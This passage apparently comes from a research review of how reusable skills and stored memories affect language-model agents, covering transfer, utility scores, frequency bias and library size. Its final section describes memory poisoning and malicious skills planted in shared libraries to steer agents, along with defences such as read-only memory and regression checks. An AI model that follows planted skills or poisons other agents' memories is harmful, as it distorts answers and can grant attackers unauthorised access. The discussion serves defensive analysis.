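Skills learned from whole tasks hurt performance on average, while skills learned from subtasks helped a little. Whole tasks rarely recur, but many tasks share a step such as logging in or finding a file. The effect can be large for a strong model. On the app tasks, code skills from whole tasks lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 68.1% to 52.3%, while code skills from subtasks raised it from 68.3% to 77.5%.

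The skills in this test come from earlier tasks, so the gain reflects transfer. But Feng and colleagues don't separate the results by how similar the old and new tasks are, so a skill from a nearly identical task counts the same as one from a very different task.

Feng and colleagues also propose a way to predict which skills will be useful. A skill's *utility* is its specificity multiplied by its abstractness. Specificity is how closely the skill matches the tasks it resembles most, and abstractness is how evenly its relevance is spread over all tasks. The agent succeeded more often on tasks for which it retrieved skills of higher utility. When they split a library in half by utility, the upper half also gave better results.

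The abstractness score depends on the mix of tasks. A skill equally relevant to every task scores 1, while one relevant to only one task in a hundred scores close to 0.01. Utility is therefore a reasonable guide to average success, but pruning a library by utility would tend to remove skills that only rare tasks need.

*EvoMoSkill* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains one general skill, several specialised ones, and a router that picks at most one specialised skill for each task. Training starts by grouping tasks into families and reserving a place for a specialised skill for each family, so even a rare family can have its own skill if it appears in training. The system retires a skill when its success rate on a fixed set of tasks declines, rather than when few tasks use it. Without retirement, scores fell by 9.7 points on average.

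EvoMoSkill raised the average scores of five models across five benchmarks by 14.9 to 23.8 percentage points compared with the same models without skills. This required a stronger model to diagnose failures and write the skills, and repeated tests of every change. The gain came mostly from training on the same kinds of task as in the final test, so it doesn't measure transfer to new kinds of task.

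Feng, Tang and colleagues came closer in one experiment by leaving a whole family of household tasks out of training and then testing the models on it. The table shows how many of those tasks each model solved.

| Family left out | Model | Family in training | Family left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with two objects (17) | Qwen3-32B | 12 | 9 |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 17 | 14 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17 | 15 |
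| Looking at an object under a lamp (18) | Qwen3-32B | 18 | 16 |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 16 | 13 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 | 18 |

The models lost at most three tasks, which suggests that skills from other families covered most of what they needed. But the paper doesn't report their results on these two families without any skills. Across all household tasks, Qwen3.5-4B solved 32% without skills, so transfer probably contributed to its 14 out of 17. Claude Opus 4.6 already solved 81% without skills and may have needed little help.

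The benefit of stored skills also depends on how the agent selects them. Qwen3.5-4B answered 81.1% of search questions correctly when a trained router chose the specialised skill, but only 67.0% when the same skills were chosen at random, slightly below the 68.2% it scored with no skills.

The evidence from robotics shows more clearly where the gain comes from. *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboSkill, in which a language-model agent controls a robot arm and turns its runs into skills made of text and code. On ten simulated tasks, skills raised first-attempt success by 12.5 to 25 points for four models. But each agent had a skill from the same task with objects in different starting positions, and all four models ranked that skill first every time.

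In a separate test, the agent had only a skill from another task. First-attempt success rose from 30% to 44% for GPT-5.6 Sol and fell from 60% to 56% for Claude Opus 5. With 50 runs each, those are seven more successes for Sol and two fewer for Opus 5, so neither change is conclusive. Both models finished sooner, with Opus 5's average time falling from 77 minutes to 44. These averages include failed runs, which an agent can shorten by giving up early. Several of the task pairs were also closely related, such as putting two cans in a basket and doing the same with cheese and butter.

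A skill learned on one benchmark can even help on another. In *EvoSkill*, Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues (2026) let an agent write a skill while it practised answering questions from unreliable search results. The skill contains instructions to try other interpretations, check several sources and keep searching before answering. On 128 questions from a different search benchmark, it raised accuracy from 43.5% to 48.8%, a gain of about seven questions. They don't compare the skill with a plain instruction to search for longer, which might have worked as well.

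As reported, these gains are much smaller when the skill comes from a different kind of task than when the agent has practised the same task or one like it. They are also calculated from averages, which a common task type can dominate.

### Looking for frequency bias in memory and skill choice

None of these studies varies how often an agent encountered a task type while keeping everything else fixed. A direct measurement of frequency bias in retrieval or skill choice is hard to find, although one may exist in such a fast-growing field.

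The closest experiment is in *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which varies how often a word appears in a skill. The researchers took 165 moments from successful runs on household tasks, where they knew the correct next action. For each moment, they chose a second action that belonged to the task but was impossible at that point, such as opening a microwave elsewhere in the house. They then wrote versions of the skill, all of equal length, in which the key word, here "microwave", appeared 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 times.

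The more often the key word appeared, the more the model favoured the impossible action. Replacing that word reduced this preference, but replacing another equally frequent word made little difference. Repetition also affected which actions the models chose. The effect was much weaker when the model received the skill as an image of the text, even though it could still identify how often the word appeared.

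This suggests how a memory made up mostly of entries about a common task type could bias an agent. The agent may retrieve several of those entries at once and read about the same actions repeatedly. But Yang and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that this happens, because they changed the wording of a skill, not the history of tasks.

Studies of large skill libraries also suggest, indirectly, that a common task type could crowd out a rare one by leaving behind many similar skills. In *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026), agents failed to load the right skill more often as the library grew. Replacing the descriptions of irrelevant skills with placeholders largely solved the problem, so the content of those descriptions did more harm than the length of the list. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) finds that accuracy drops beyond a certain library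 size, mainly because agents confuse similar skills.

Selection can also be biased for reasons other than frequency. *BiasBusters* (2025) finds that models systematically prefer some tools over others that do the same job. A test of frequency bias would therefore have to swap which task type is common and check whether the agent's preference changes with it. The agents of Xiong and colleagues would suit such a test. One could keep the records of a rare task type fixed, gradually add records of a common type, and measure accuracy on the rare type alone.

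### Tampered memories and shared skills

An agent usually treats its stored memory as unaltered by others. One possible meaning of a "benign" environment is that nobody fakes signals to exploit the agent, and tampering with its memory breaks that condition. *FSFM* (2026), which proposes a method for selective forgetting, lists *memory poisoning* among the risks of stored memory. An attacker who changes the stored data could distort the agent's answers, disrupt its work or gain unauthorised access.

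Sharing skills can help agents, but it also gives attackers more opportunity to manipulate them. In the RoboSkill simulation, Kimi K3, a weaker model, succeeded on its first attempt in 12% of runs by itself and in 42% to 66% with skills written by stronger models. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues note that an attacker could steer an agent by adding a malicious skill to a library, through the same mechanism that makes useful skills work. They leave detecting such skills to future work.

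Experiments with faulty entries give a rough idea of how sensitive agents are to them, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed, because an attacker would choose errors more carefully. When Xiong and colleagues added random errors to the driving agent's initial records, its performance dropped sharply within 500 tasks. Wang and colleagues gave an agent deliberately incorrect skills for 30 app tasks. It solved six (20%), compared with seven (23%) without skills and 12 (40%) with correct ones.

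Harm doesn't even require an attacker. Lee and colleagues cite research in which agents behaved less safely after reusing experience from harmless tasks.

Some measures against ordinary errors should also make tampering harder. Lee and colleagues give the agent read-only access to its memory while it works, so nothing it encounters during a task can change the entries. The entries link to the original runs, which lets an agent check where a lesson came from but offers little protection if an attacker can forge the run as well. EvoMoSkill compares each new version of a skill with the old one and rejects the new version if too many tasks that always succeeded before now always fail. Removing this check lowered scores by 6.4 points on average, even without an attacker.

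Tests of this kind can catch only harm that appears on the test tasks. A small random sample of tasks would probably miss a malicious skill that causes harm only on a rare task type. Reviewers would need to deliberately include rare and high-risk tasks, and to check each skill's instructions as well as its success rate.
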